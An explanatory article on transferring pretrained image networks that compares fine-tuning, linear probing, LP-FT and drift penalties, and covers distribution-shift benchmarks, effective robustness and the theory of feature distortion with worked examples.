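# Fine-tuning, linear probing and learning without forgetting: how to transfer a pretrained network and keep it robust to distribution shift

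## What are the ways to transfer a pretrained network, and how is robustness measured?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on a large dataset and then reusing it for a task that has much less data. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) calls the first stage pretraining, which can use data with or without labels, and the second stage adaptation. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from image recognition, where the pretraining data has often been ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 object classes. More recent networks such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. The new task can be almost anything with a few thousand labelled examples, such as telling bird species apart or finding tumours in tissue slides.

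The gain from pretraining can be large, but it varies across inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining on ImageNet typically raises a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. A pretrained network adapted to CIFAR-10 gets only 82% on STL, a different collection of photographs of nearly the same classes. How far accuracy falls on unfamiliar data depends partly on how the network was adapted.

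### The feature extractor and the head

Kumar and colleagues write the adapted network as f(x) = v·g(x). The feature extractor g is every layer but the last, and it turns an input x into a vector of k numbers, the features. The head v is the final linear layer. It holds k weights for each class and uses them to compute that class's score, a weighted sum of the features. The network predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, k is 2,048, so a head for 100 classes has about 205,000 weights, while the extractor has more than 20 million. The old head scores only the old classes, so practitioners usually replace it with one whose weights start at random values or zero.

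CLIP has a second network that encodes text into the same feature space as images. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the encoded class names can serve directly as the weights of the head. This gives a "zero-shot" classifier, meaning one that has not been trained on the new task. CLIP can therefore have useful accuracy on the new task before any adaptation, unlike an ordinary pretrained network with a random head.

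### Three families of method

Fine-tuning (FT) updates all the weights in both g and v, starting from the pretrained g and, unless stated otherwise, a new head initialized randomly or to zero. Every training step requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network, and each new task needs its own full copy of the weights. FT can learn features that pretraining did not produce, but it doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on inputs or tasks missing from the new training data. The usual precaution is a small learning rate. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used between a tenth and a fiftieth of the original rate, though they regard this as only an indirect way to preserve what the network had learned.

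Linear probing (LP) freezes g and trains only the new head. It takes little compute, because each training image passes through the extractor only once and the rest is ordinary linear classification. With the usual logistic loss the problem is convex, so the head's random starting point hardly matters. However, if g gives two classes overlapping features, no choice of v can separate them. LP leaves the features unchanged, but the classifier may still not be robust, because the head learns from the new task's training data and may rely on features that stop being informative on other distributions. LP-FT first trains the head by linear probing, then fine-tunes all weights starting from that head, which takes little more compute than FT alone.

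Training with a drift penalty updates all the weights too, but minimises a sum:

task loss + λ · R

R measures how far the network has moved from a reference network, usually its own pretrained state, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Yuan and colleagues group existing penalties by whether they compare the two networks' weights, features, or outputs. Output LwF, the original form of learning without forgetting, compares output probabilities for the old task. Feature LwF, a later variant, compares features at the penultimate layer. A related loss, Hints, trains a network to reproduce the intermediate activations of a separate teacher network through a learned mapping.

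With λ at zero, all of these are plain FT. The effect of increasing λ depends on R. A very strong penalty on the extractor's weights amounts to LP. A very strong penalty on features holds them in place only for the images on which the penalty is computed, normally the new task's training images, and does not directly constrain them on other inputs. A very strong output penalty leaves still more freedom, because features can change a good deal without altering the old task's probabilities. Yuan and colleagues argue that weights, features and outputs are therefore all imperfect proxies for what matters under shift, which is how much the function itself changes on unfamiliar inputs. Their own penalty compares outputs on artificially altered copies of the training images.

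Learning without forgetting records the original network's outputs on the new images once, before training, and Li and Hoiem report that it is only slightly slower than fine-tuning. It needs none of the old training data, which may be private or lost. It does require choosing λ, which in practice takes several training runs.

### Kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) test data comes from the same source as the new task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data comes from a different source. The classes normally stay the same while the inputs change. OOD data covers quite different situations, and a method that does well in one may do badly in another.

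Some test sets contain new renditions of the same classes, such as ImageNet-R, which has paintings, sculptures and cartoons of 200 ImageNet classes. Others contain new subpopulations. In Living-17, the class "bear" may consist of black bears and sloth bears in training, and of brown bears and polar bears at test time. The place or time can also change, as when a satellite image classifier trained on one continent is used on another, or a tumour detector is used in a new hospital.

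Image corruptions are artificial. The ImageNet-C benchmark has 19 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five levels of severity. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) apply this benchmark to several smaller datasets.

Adversarial perturbations are a different sort of thing again. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, state the attacker's problem as finding the change δ to an image that maximises the classifier's loss, subject to a bound ε on the size of δ. A common bound lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice. This is a worst case, computed against one particular network, so there is no fixed set of adversarial test images in the way that there is a fixed set of sketches. The measured accuracy is also only as trustworthy as the attack. Several published defences collapsed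 once someone tried a stronger one. (ImageNet-A, despite its name, contains no perturbations. It consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.)

The distinction between natural and artificial shifts matters in practice. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The ranking of methods can also vary among natural shifts. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), fine-tuned networks did better than distilled ones on ImageNet-A in all three runs but worse on ImageNet-R in all three, so an average over test sets can hide differences in which method is more robust.

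Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, draw a further distinction between shifts that introduce unfamiliar inputs and shifts that only change the proportions of familiar ones. A shift from daytime to night-time photographs is of the first kind, because the lighting is unfamiliar. An example of the second is a training set in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in the test data. A classifier that relies on the background will fail on this test data, even though nothing in it is new. They prove, for logistic regression, that the training data alone determines the classifier's behaviour on the kinds of input it covers, and that the starting weights affect only its behaviour on other inputs. Pretraining can therefore help with the night-time photographs but not with the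 misleading backgrounds, and their experiments on image networks fit that rule of thumb.

OOD is also defined relative to the new task's training data, so the network may have already seen similar data during pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the possibility that standard "unseen domain" benchmarks are easy for CLIP because its web-scale pretraining data covered those domains. Good accuracy on sketches may come more from having seen many sketches during pretraining than from a general ability to extrapolate.

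### Two meanings of "keeping robustness"

In papers on transfer, "keeping a network robust" can refer to two different aims. One is to preserve the robustness that comes from broad pretraining. CLIP handles photographs, drawings and cartoons fairly well because it was trained on an enormous variety of images, and adapting it to photographs alone may reduce that robustness. The natural comparison is with the pretrained network itself.

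The other aim is to keep robustness that comes from special training on corrupted or adversarial images. Such training takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to do it once and then adapt the network to new tasks with clean images only. Shafahi and colleagues study this for adversarial perturbations, and Pogoncheff and Beyeler for corruptions. Clean images contain no examples of either, so robustness on the new task depends almost entirely on what carries over from the source training. That training may be quite narrow, and a network that is very robust on ten classes of small photographs can still have poor features for two hundred other classes. Preserving features makes much more sense when they suit the new task, so a result about one aim can't be assumed to hold for the other.

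### Measures of robustness

OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on the shifted test set, which is the accuracy a user gets under that shift. ID accuracy confounds it as a measure of robustness, because networks with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy and found that, for many shifts, networks with different architectures and training settings fall close to a single line. These included shifts in satellite images and wildlife camera photos.

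Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, is the residual from that line. One takes a baseline set of ordinary models and rescales their accuracies with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which makes the trend straighter. One then fits a line with slope w and intercept b, and converts it back into a prediction β(x) of OOD accuracy from ID accuracy x:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

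A model on the line has zero effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also measure how much an intervention changes OOD accuracy, since a method could raise effective robustness while lowering both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. For a zero-shot network such as CLIP, the corresponding figure is OOD accuracy after adaptation minus OOD accuracy before it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the baseline line has w = 1 and b = −ln 3, so the odds of a correct answer under shift are a third of the odds on ID data. At 80% ID accuracy, the odds are 4 to 1 on ID data and 4 to 3 under shift, which gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 57%. At 90% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is 75%. Models A and B come from different pretrained networks.

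| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 66% | 72% |
| OOD accuracy predicted from the line | 57% | 75% |
| Effective robustness | +9 points | −3 points |
| OOD accuracy before adaptation | 60% | 77% |
| Change from the pretrained model | +6 points | −5 points |

B is the better classifier to deploy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. A has much higher effective robustness, and adaptation raised its OOD accuracy but lowered B's. If both models had started from the same pretrained network, ranking them by the change in OOD accuracy would have given the same order as ranking them by OOD accuracy, because the same starting accuracy would have been subtracted from each.

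Pogoncheff and Beyeler also use the performance gap recovered, which suits robustness from special training:

gap recovered = (accuracy after transfer − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

"Before" is a network trained on the clean target data without transferring robustness, and the ceiling is a network trained directly on corrupted target images. If accuracy is 64% before and the ceiling is 80%, model A in the example recovers an eighth of the gap and model B recovers half. Pogoncheff and Beyeler clip the value to between 0 and 1, so a method that lowers accuracy scores 0, the same as one that has no effect. Their accuracies also pool clean and corrupted images, so a change in clean accuracy alone can shift the value slightly.

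Effective robustness needs more care than the other measures. It assumes a linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted distributions, but Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for a tissue-classification task. Its size also depends on the shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. None had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a close replica of the original test set, while some scored far higher on sketches.

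A more serious problem arises when the models have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test set came from YFCC. When they instead predicted OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank considerably. This matters for claims that fine-tuning destroys CLIP's effective robustness. ImageNet is not really ID data for CLIP until after fine-tuning, and that change alone may explain some of the measured loss.

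A fall in effective robustness does not necessarily mean that the network has become worse under shift. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that effective robustness declined during training while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of ability on tasks or concepts that the network handled before adaptation. Li and Hoiem measure it by testing the adapted network on the old task with the old head. After they fine-tuned a scene-recognition network on bird species, its accuracy on scenes was 8.4 points lower. Such a drop could mean that the network has lost the information, or only that its features have changed and the old head no longer fits them. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023) therefore reports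 both zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe on datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning. If the new probe's accuracy also falls, the features themselves have become less useful for those concepts.

This differs from OOD accuracy on the new task, which is measured on the new task's own classes in unfamiliar form. For example, a CLIP-like network might classify drawings of kitchen utensils with 60% accuracy and bird species with 50% accuracy. After fine-tuning on photographs of utensils, its accuracy might rise to 68% on the drawings and fall to 20% on birds. The network has become more accurate under shift on its new task but has forgotten a great deal. Linear probing can have the opposite effect. It leaves the extractor unchanged, so with the original text-derived head the network still classifies birds with exactly 50% accuracy. However, the new utensil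 head may rely on colour and metallic shine, so its accuracy on pencil drawings could be well below 60%.

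## Why can updating all the weights do worse under shift than training only a linear head?

Fine-tuning could in principle find any classifier that linear probing can, since it trains the same kind of head and can leave the extractor's weights unchanged. It also usually fits the new task better. If it then does worse on unfamiliar inputs, the cause must be how training changes the weights. A large network can fit the same training images with many different sets of weights, and these can give different predictions on other inputs.

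In 2022, Kumar and colleagues showed how this happens in a network simple enough to allow proofs, and called the problem feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs. The final head suits the changed features and does badly on the other inputs.

### A two-layer linear model

The proofs replace the deep extractor with a matrix. An input x is a list of d numbers, a k × d matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v takes a weighted sum of those features to give the output vᵀBx. The task is regression with squared loss. The correct answer is v⋆ᵀB⋆x for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where B⋆ and v⋆ are the ideal extractor and head. Their product is a single vector of d weights, w⋆.

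Pretraining gives an extractor B₀ that differs from B⋆ by at most ε, ignoring rotations of the features, which the head can undo. Kumar and colleagues expect ε to be small when the pretraining data covered both ID and OOD inputs.

The training data leave much of the network undetermined. Typical sizes in their account are 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features, and training inputs that span a 5,000-dimensional subspace S. The remaining 5,000 directions, at right angles to S, occur in the OOD data but never in training.

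Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, so a reckless learning rate can't be to blame for the results. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the answers in Y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the extractor is

∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The gradient ends in X, and Xu = 0 for any direction u orthogonal to every training input. The features Bu therefore keep their pretrained values throughout training, while the features of the training inputs generally change. The network's output on u still changes, because the head changes and all inputs share it.

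The head and the extractor also move together. Throughout FT,

vvᵀ − BBᵀ = constant

This is the balancedness invariant, which earlier work on linear networks had established. Differentiating confirms it, because the same prediction errors drive both sets of weights and the two changes cancel. If the head has to grow a lot, the extractor has to grow with it, but it can grow only in the directions that the training data contain.

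### A worked example

In a simple example, a network takes two numbers as input and computes one feature from them. The pretrained extractor is b = (1, 1), so the feature is the sum of the two numbers. The true rule is w = (2, 2), or twice the sum, so a head of 2 on the pretrained feature would be right for every input. The head v starts at 0, and the only training input is (1, 0), whose correct answer is 2.

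Linear probing keeps b fixed and raises v to 2. It then correctly predicts 2 × 1 = 2 on the unseen input (0, 1).

FT raises v and b₁ together but can't change b₂, because the training input has a zero in that position. The invariant reduces to v² − b₁², which stays at its initial value of −1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, and solving the two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The network then fits the training input exactly, but on (0, 1) it predicts 1.25 × 1 = 1.25. FT split the necessary increase between the head and the feature, and only the head's share affects the prediction on the unseen input.

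Stopping sooner wouldn't help. The head rises steadily from 0 to 1.25, so the prediction on (0, 1) is closest to the truth at the very end. What does help is a better starting value for the head:

| Head at the start | b₁ after FT | v after FT | Prediction on (0, 1), where the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

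If the head starts at 2, the value LP finds, FT has nothing to correct. LP-FT is based on this idea. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a related result for two-layer linear networks, where the features move less the longer the head trains alone before FT begins.

The training input matters too. If it had been (1, 1), with the answer 4, FT would have scaled b₁ and b₂ equally, changing the features without distorting them, and the prediction on (0, 1) would have been right. Kumar and colleagues point out that this requires the pretrained features to line up exactly with the training data, which even slight randomness in either rules out.

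### The lower bound on fine-tuning's error

Theorem 3.3 generalises the example. At every moment of FT,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

where L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD data.

The feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained and the ideal extractor. It enters the bound with a minus sign, so the bound weakens as the features get worse, and for poor enough features it drops below zero and becomes uninformative. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound weakens, even though worse features might be expected to increase the error, because the extractor's flaws and the changes from FT could in principle cancel out. They think this is very unlikely but could not exclude it.

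The head alignment error φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal one:

φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|

φ is zero if v₀ = v⋆ and large if v₀ = 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that φ is also unlikely to be small for a head with normally distributed weights, whatever their variance.

The principal angle θ_max describes how the pretrained features relate to the gaps in the training data. The features respond to k directions of the input space. Each unit vector in the span of those directions has a part that lies outside S, possibly of length zero, and cos θ_max is the smallest length of that part. In the worked example, the feature responds to the direction (1, 1), half of which the training data cover, and the cosine is 0.71. If the features respond to even one direction that lies entirely inside S, the cosine is zero and the bound again gives no information. Kumar and colleagues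 prove that FT makes errors in some directions outside the training span. They conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest, which would show that it makes errors in all of them.

σ_min(Σ) measures how strongly the OOD data are present in their weakest direction. The bound is divided by the square root of the number of features, k, which is about 45 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The proof also drops constant factors. The formula shows what the error depends on, but it can't be used to calculate the error of a real network.

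The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some moment FT did well in all directions. Outside S the features are still the pretrained ones, so the head must be close to v⋆. The head started far from v⋆, so it must have moved a long way, and by the balancedness invariant the extractor must have changed a lot inside S. The changed features then give wrong predictions inside S when combined with the ideal head. In the worked example, a correct prediction on (0, 1) requires v = 2, which forces b₁ up to 2.24, so the prediction on the training input is 4.47 instead of 2.

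### The comparison with linear probing

A lower bound on FT's error doesn't show that LP is any better. Theorem 3.5 supplies the comparison. As the pretrained extractor approaches the ideal one,

L_ood(LP) / L_ood(FT) → 0

in probability, wherever one stops FT. LP's root error is at most proportional to ε, so it vanishes as the features become perfect, while FT's error stays above a positive floor. The theorem requires at least as many training examples as there are dimensions in S. It also requires that no direction the ideal features respond to lies wholly inside or wholly outside S.

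On in-distribution (ID) data, the ranking reverses. Proposition 3.6 assumes that the pretrained features are slightly wrong, so no linear head on top of them can reproduce the true rule. If fine-tuning converges to a local minimum of its loss, it almost surely has a lower ID error than linear probing, because it can correct the features for the kind of input it trains on.

In a slightly larger example, FT fits the training data better than LP but does worse on an unseen input. Let the extractor be (1, 1, 1) and the true weights be (2, 2.2, 2), and train on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). LP's best head is 2.1, which is off by 0.1 on both training inputs, while FT fits both exactly. On the unseen input (0, 0, 1), where the answer is 2, LP predicts 2.1 and FT predicts 1.46.

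These results depend on the strong assumptions that the network is linear, the pretrained features are good, and the OOD inputs contain directions completely absent from training. The theorems therefore don't cover a shift that only changes the proportions of familiar inputs, such as cats and dogs swapping backgrounds. In a deep network, the same weights process familiar and unfamiliar images, so the features of unfamiliar ones aren't guaranteed to stay fixed during fine-tuning. The theorems also concern squared error, but a classifier that outputs a score of 1.25 instead of 2 may still choose the right class. Kumar and colleagues list nonlinear activations, different learning rates for different layers, and explicit regularization as open problems.

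FT may also do worse than LP without any shift if the training set is very small, because the set then spans few directions and even ID test inputs fall partly outside its span. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, LP did better in some cases with very few examples, but FT did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, apply the gradient argument to active fine-tuning, where only a small, carefully chosen part of the data is labelled because the budget is limited. They acknowledge that the linear analysis is a simplification.

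### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared FT and LP on ten shifts to see whether deep networks behave the same way. They started from a CLIP vision transformer for ImageNet and from ResNet-50 networks for everything else. The ResNet for DomainNet was pretrained on CLIP's captioned images, and the one for the satellite task on unlabelled satellite images. The rest were pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet photographs.

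They tried six learning rates for FT, and for LP they fitted a regularized logistic regression on the frozen features. They chose the settings and the stopping point by ID validation accuracy and used OOD data only for the final evaluation. The results are averages of three runs, except on ImageNet, where they tried three learning rates and ran each setting once.

| Training data | OOD test data | ID: FT | ID: LP | OOD: FT | OOD: LP |
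|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes of the same 30 categories | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | other subtypes of the same 17 animal groups | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, paintings, clip art | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
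| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average (six ID datasets, ten OOD) | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

On average, fine-tuning is about 2 points ahead of linear probing on in-distribution data and 7 points behind on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Three large gaps raise the OOD average. Linear probing leads by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, while its median lead over all ten shifts is only 4.5 points. All three gaps come from CLIP networks, whose pretraining data included drawings and paintings as well as photographs. This fits the condition that the pretrained features must be good for the OOD inputs.

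DomainNet has the largest OOD gap in the study, but it shows no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, because FT also did worse than linear probing on ID data, by 5 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at around 20,000 images, may have been too small.

Fine-tuning beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Both test sets were deliberately collected with the same procedure as the original dataset, so their inputs contain little that is new. Fine-tuning's in-distribution advantage therefore carries over, as the theory would suggest, and grows to almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1. Fine-tuning can also win when the pretrained features are poor.

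Living-17 illustrates the theory more cleanly than DomainNet. As Kumar and colleagues note in their slides on the paper, the network had been pretrained on unlabelled pictures of various kinds of bear, so its features were likely to suit the kinds that appear only at test time. LP beat FT by 4 points on the unfamiliar animals and lost by less than 1 point on the familiar ones. LP also beat FT under shift with two CLIP networks, by 79% to 67% with a ResNet-50 and by 88% to 82% with a vision transformer. A network trained on Living-17 from scratch reached only 58%, so FT kept most of the benefit of pretraining even where it lost to LP.

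Fine-tuning on ImageNet used randomly cropped and flipped images while linear probing used plain ones, which could have confounded the comparison. But when Kumar and colleagues repeated fine-tuning without the cropping and flipping, it did worse on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

### Is distortion the cause?

Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish distortion from ordinary overfitting, where a network trains for too long and learns quirks of the training set. If overfitting were the only cause, stopping training at the right moment would fix the problem. To test this, Kumar and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by OOD test accuracy, which no practitioner could do, and stopped FT at its best point. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for FT and 67.1% for LP, so most of the gap remained.

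On STL, the gap between LP and FT shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and on the satellite images FT moved ahead, 40% to 37%. The paper's claim that FT never overtakes LP at any point in training is therefore too strong, though it holds by a wide margin on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

As a more direct test, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each Living-17 image's features before and after FT. The average was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, and the difference is far larger than the measurement error, but it is small. The OOD features still moved 89% as far as the ID ones, whereas in the linear model features outside the training span don't move at all. Euclidean distance also changes when all the features are rescaled, even if the rescaling is harmless.

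ID features moved further than OOD features on four of the five datasets where Kumar and colleagues measured this. On the fifth, the satellite data, OOD features moved further. Early stopping also put fine-tuning ahead of linear probing on this dataset, so the theory seems to fit it poorly. Its pretrained features may be weak, since ID accuracy was below 60% for both methods.

The best evidence that feature distortion is the mechanism comes from changing training to limit how much the pretrained features move. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues tried three such changes: a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the extractor, a penalty on movement of the extractor's weights, and a frozen extractor with a second, trainable network beside it. OOD accuracy was 80.4%, 80.0% and 81.0% respectively, against 77.7% for plain FT in the same comparison and 82.2% for LP. Each change recovered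 between half and three quarters of the gap between FT and LP. This is consistent with distortion causing much of the gap, but all three changes also restrict the network in ways that could reduce overfitting.

### Extensions of the theory in 2026

In the worked example, a faster head helps because it does more of the fitting before the feature changes. If the head learns η times as fast as the extractor, the conserved quantity becomes v²/η − b₁². With η = 10, FT ends at v ≈ 1.75 and predicts 1.75 on the unseen input, compared with 1.25 at equal rates. With η = 100, the head does nearly all the fitting and FT predicts 1.96.

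Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a nonlinear network in the limit where the head adapts infinitely fast. ReLU is the standard activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The correct answer is the sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons. Pretraining has already found m of them, and one spare neuron, with tiny random weights, must learn the last. They prove that in this limit the spare neuron learns the missing feature while the pretrained neurons stay essentially fixed. The number of examples this takes grows with the input dimension and doesn't depend on m. The proof assumes that the m + 1 features are at right angles and that the input dimension is large compared with m².

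The experiments used 20 pretrained neurons, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. To measure distortion, they refitted the output weights after training and tested the network on the original pretraining task. This is a better measure than Euclidean distance because it excludes changes that a new head could undo. Ordinary FT distorted the pretrained features from the start, and its test error got worse as it fitted the training data. LP caused no distortion, but its error levelled off early because the old features can't express the new one. Training with a fast head caused almost no distortion and did much better than either.

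The test inputs in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so distortion hurt test performance even without a shift. This seems to conflict with Proposition 3.6, where FT always does better than linear probing on ID data. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Proposition 3.6 assumes enough examples to cover every direction in which ID inputs vary. Boursier and Flammarion's network has over 10,000 hidden weights, so it can fit its 4,000 training examples in many ways that generalize poorly.

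FT's prediction on the unseen input also depends heavily on the scale of the pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues fix. Suppose the extractor in the worked example were (3, 3), with the same truth and the head still starting at 0. A small head would then be enough to fit the training data, so the feature would barely move and FT would predict 1.95 on the unseen input. With an extractor of (⅓, ⅓), FT would predict 0.46. LP would predict 2 in both cases.

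In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive the exact generalization error of diagonal linear networks, which give each input dimension its own pair of weights. They find that the relative size of the layers' weights before pretraining determines how much fine-tuning changes the pretrained features. When the earlier layer's weights are relatively large, the network reuses its features with little change. When those weights are relatively small, the network adapts its features more, which helps if the new task needs only a few of the old ones. The researchers also prove that no setting achieves the full benefit of both reuse and adaptation.

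They also tested this on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers led to better accuracy after FT, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test images. In the worked example, FT distorts small features most, so a setting that helps on ID data could well do harm under shift. This would be worth testing directly.

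### Recent experiments

FT can also do worse than LP outside image recognition. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two methods on networks pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. FT scored below LP in 28 of 109 conditions, and the result depended heavily on the network. EEGPT scored lower with FT than with LP in 19 of 24 conditions. Its average drop over all 24 was 5.1 points, and on one dataset its score fell from 53.6 to 34.0. Another network, CBraMod, scored higher with FT in 19 of 25 conditions, with an average gain of 5.9 points.

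The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, and the difference between the networks to their pretraining objectives. Distortion is a plausible cause, since the datasets are small and the heads start at random values. But the paper compares only linear probing and full fine-tuning, with no method meant to prevent distortion, so it can't rule out overfitting.

A trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy does not always appear. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a vision transformer, including LP and full FT. They trained it on one DomainNet domain at a time and tested it on the others, and found that OOD robustness closely tracked accuracy. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the method with the higher ID accuracy did worse under shift in seven of the ten cases. DomainNet was an exception, as LP had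 the higher accuracy both ID and OOD.

This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the pretrained features may not have been good enough for its conditions to hold. Li and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images. Kumar and colleagues had used CLIP for DomainNet because pretraining on ImageNet alone does not give high accuracy on that dataset. They wrote that with such features they would not necessarily expect LP to do better than fine-tuning.

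## Does training the head first remove the trade-off?

LP-FT removes most of the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy when the pretrained features suit the new task. When the features are weaker, LP-FT can keep the network too close to its starting point, and plain fine-tuning sometimes does better. Even when LP-FT improves accuracy, it doesn't always improve calibration or the network's ability to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classes.

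### The two stages

The second stage of LP-FT, which trains all the weights starting from the probed head, usually uses a lower learning rate than plain FT. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tried rates ten times lower for this stage than for FT, because low rates had given the best ID validation accuracy on their other datasets. They also gave both methods exactly the same compute on ImageNet, running FT for ten passes through the data and each stage of LP-FT for five.

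The recipe was in use before the theory was developed. Kumar and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper on robot control, a 2021 paper on medical images and a pet-classification lesson from fastai, which teaches deep learning online. These sources used it as a rule of thumb for training, not to improve robustness.

In the worked example with b = (1, 1), the second stage changes nothing when the head starts at the probed value of 2, because the prediction error on the training input is already zero. The gradients for the head and the extractor are both proportional to that error, so they are zero too.

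When the features are slightly wrong, probing leaves some training error for the second stage to reduce. In the example with extractor (1, 1, 1), true weights (2, 2.2, 2) and training data for only the first two inputs, the second stage moves the first two feature weights to 0.95 and 1.05 and leaves the probed head at almost exactly 2.1. LP-FT then fits the training data perfectly, as FT does, but predicts 2.10 on the unseen input, where the true value is 2 and FT predicted 1.46.

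With poor features, probing first makes little difference. Suppose the extractor is (1, 3, 1) and the true weights are (2, 2, 2). The best head on these features is 0.8, a bad compromise between the two training inputs. On the unseen input, LP predicts 0.80, FT 0.86 and LP-FT 0.89, all far below the correct value of 2.

### What the theory proves

Proposition 3.7 states the benefit formally for the two-layer linear model. It assumes that the pretrained features are perfect, B₀ = UB⋆ for some rotation U, and that no direction they respond to lies wholly inside or wholly outside the span of the training data. Then, at every moment t of fine-tuning,

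L_ood(t) > 0 if the head starts at random normal values (FT)

L_ood(t) = 0 if the head starts at the linear probing solution (LP-FT)

The proof is the same as in the first example. With perfect features, the ideal head is the only minimum of the probing loss. Starting from that head, the network makes no errors on the training data, so both gradients are zero and gradient flow stays at the starting point.

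The proposition is severely limited by its assumption of perfect features. With perfect features, LP alone already has zero OOD error, so the proposition shows only that fine-tuning afterwards does no harm. Kumar and colleagues call it a "first cut result". They could prove a lower bound on the error from a badly chosen head, but no upper bound on the error from a good one when the features are imperfect. In that setting, the path of fine-tuning generally has no closed form.

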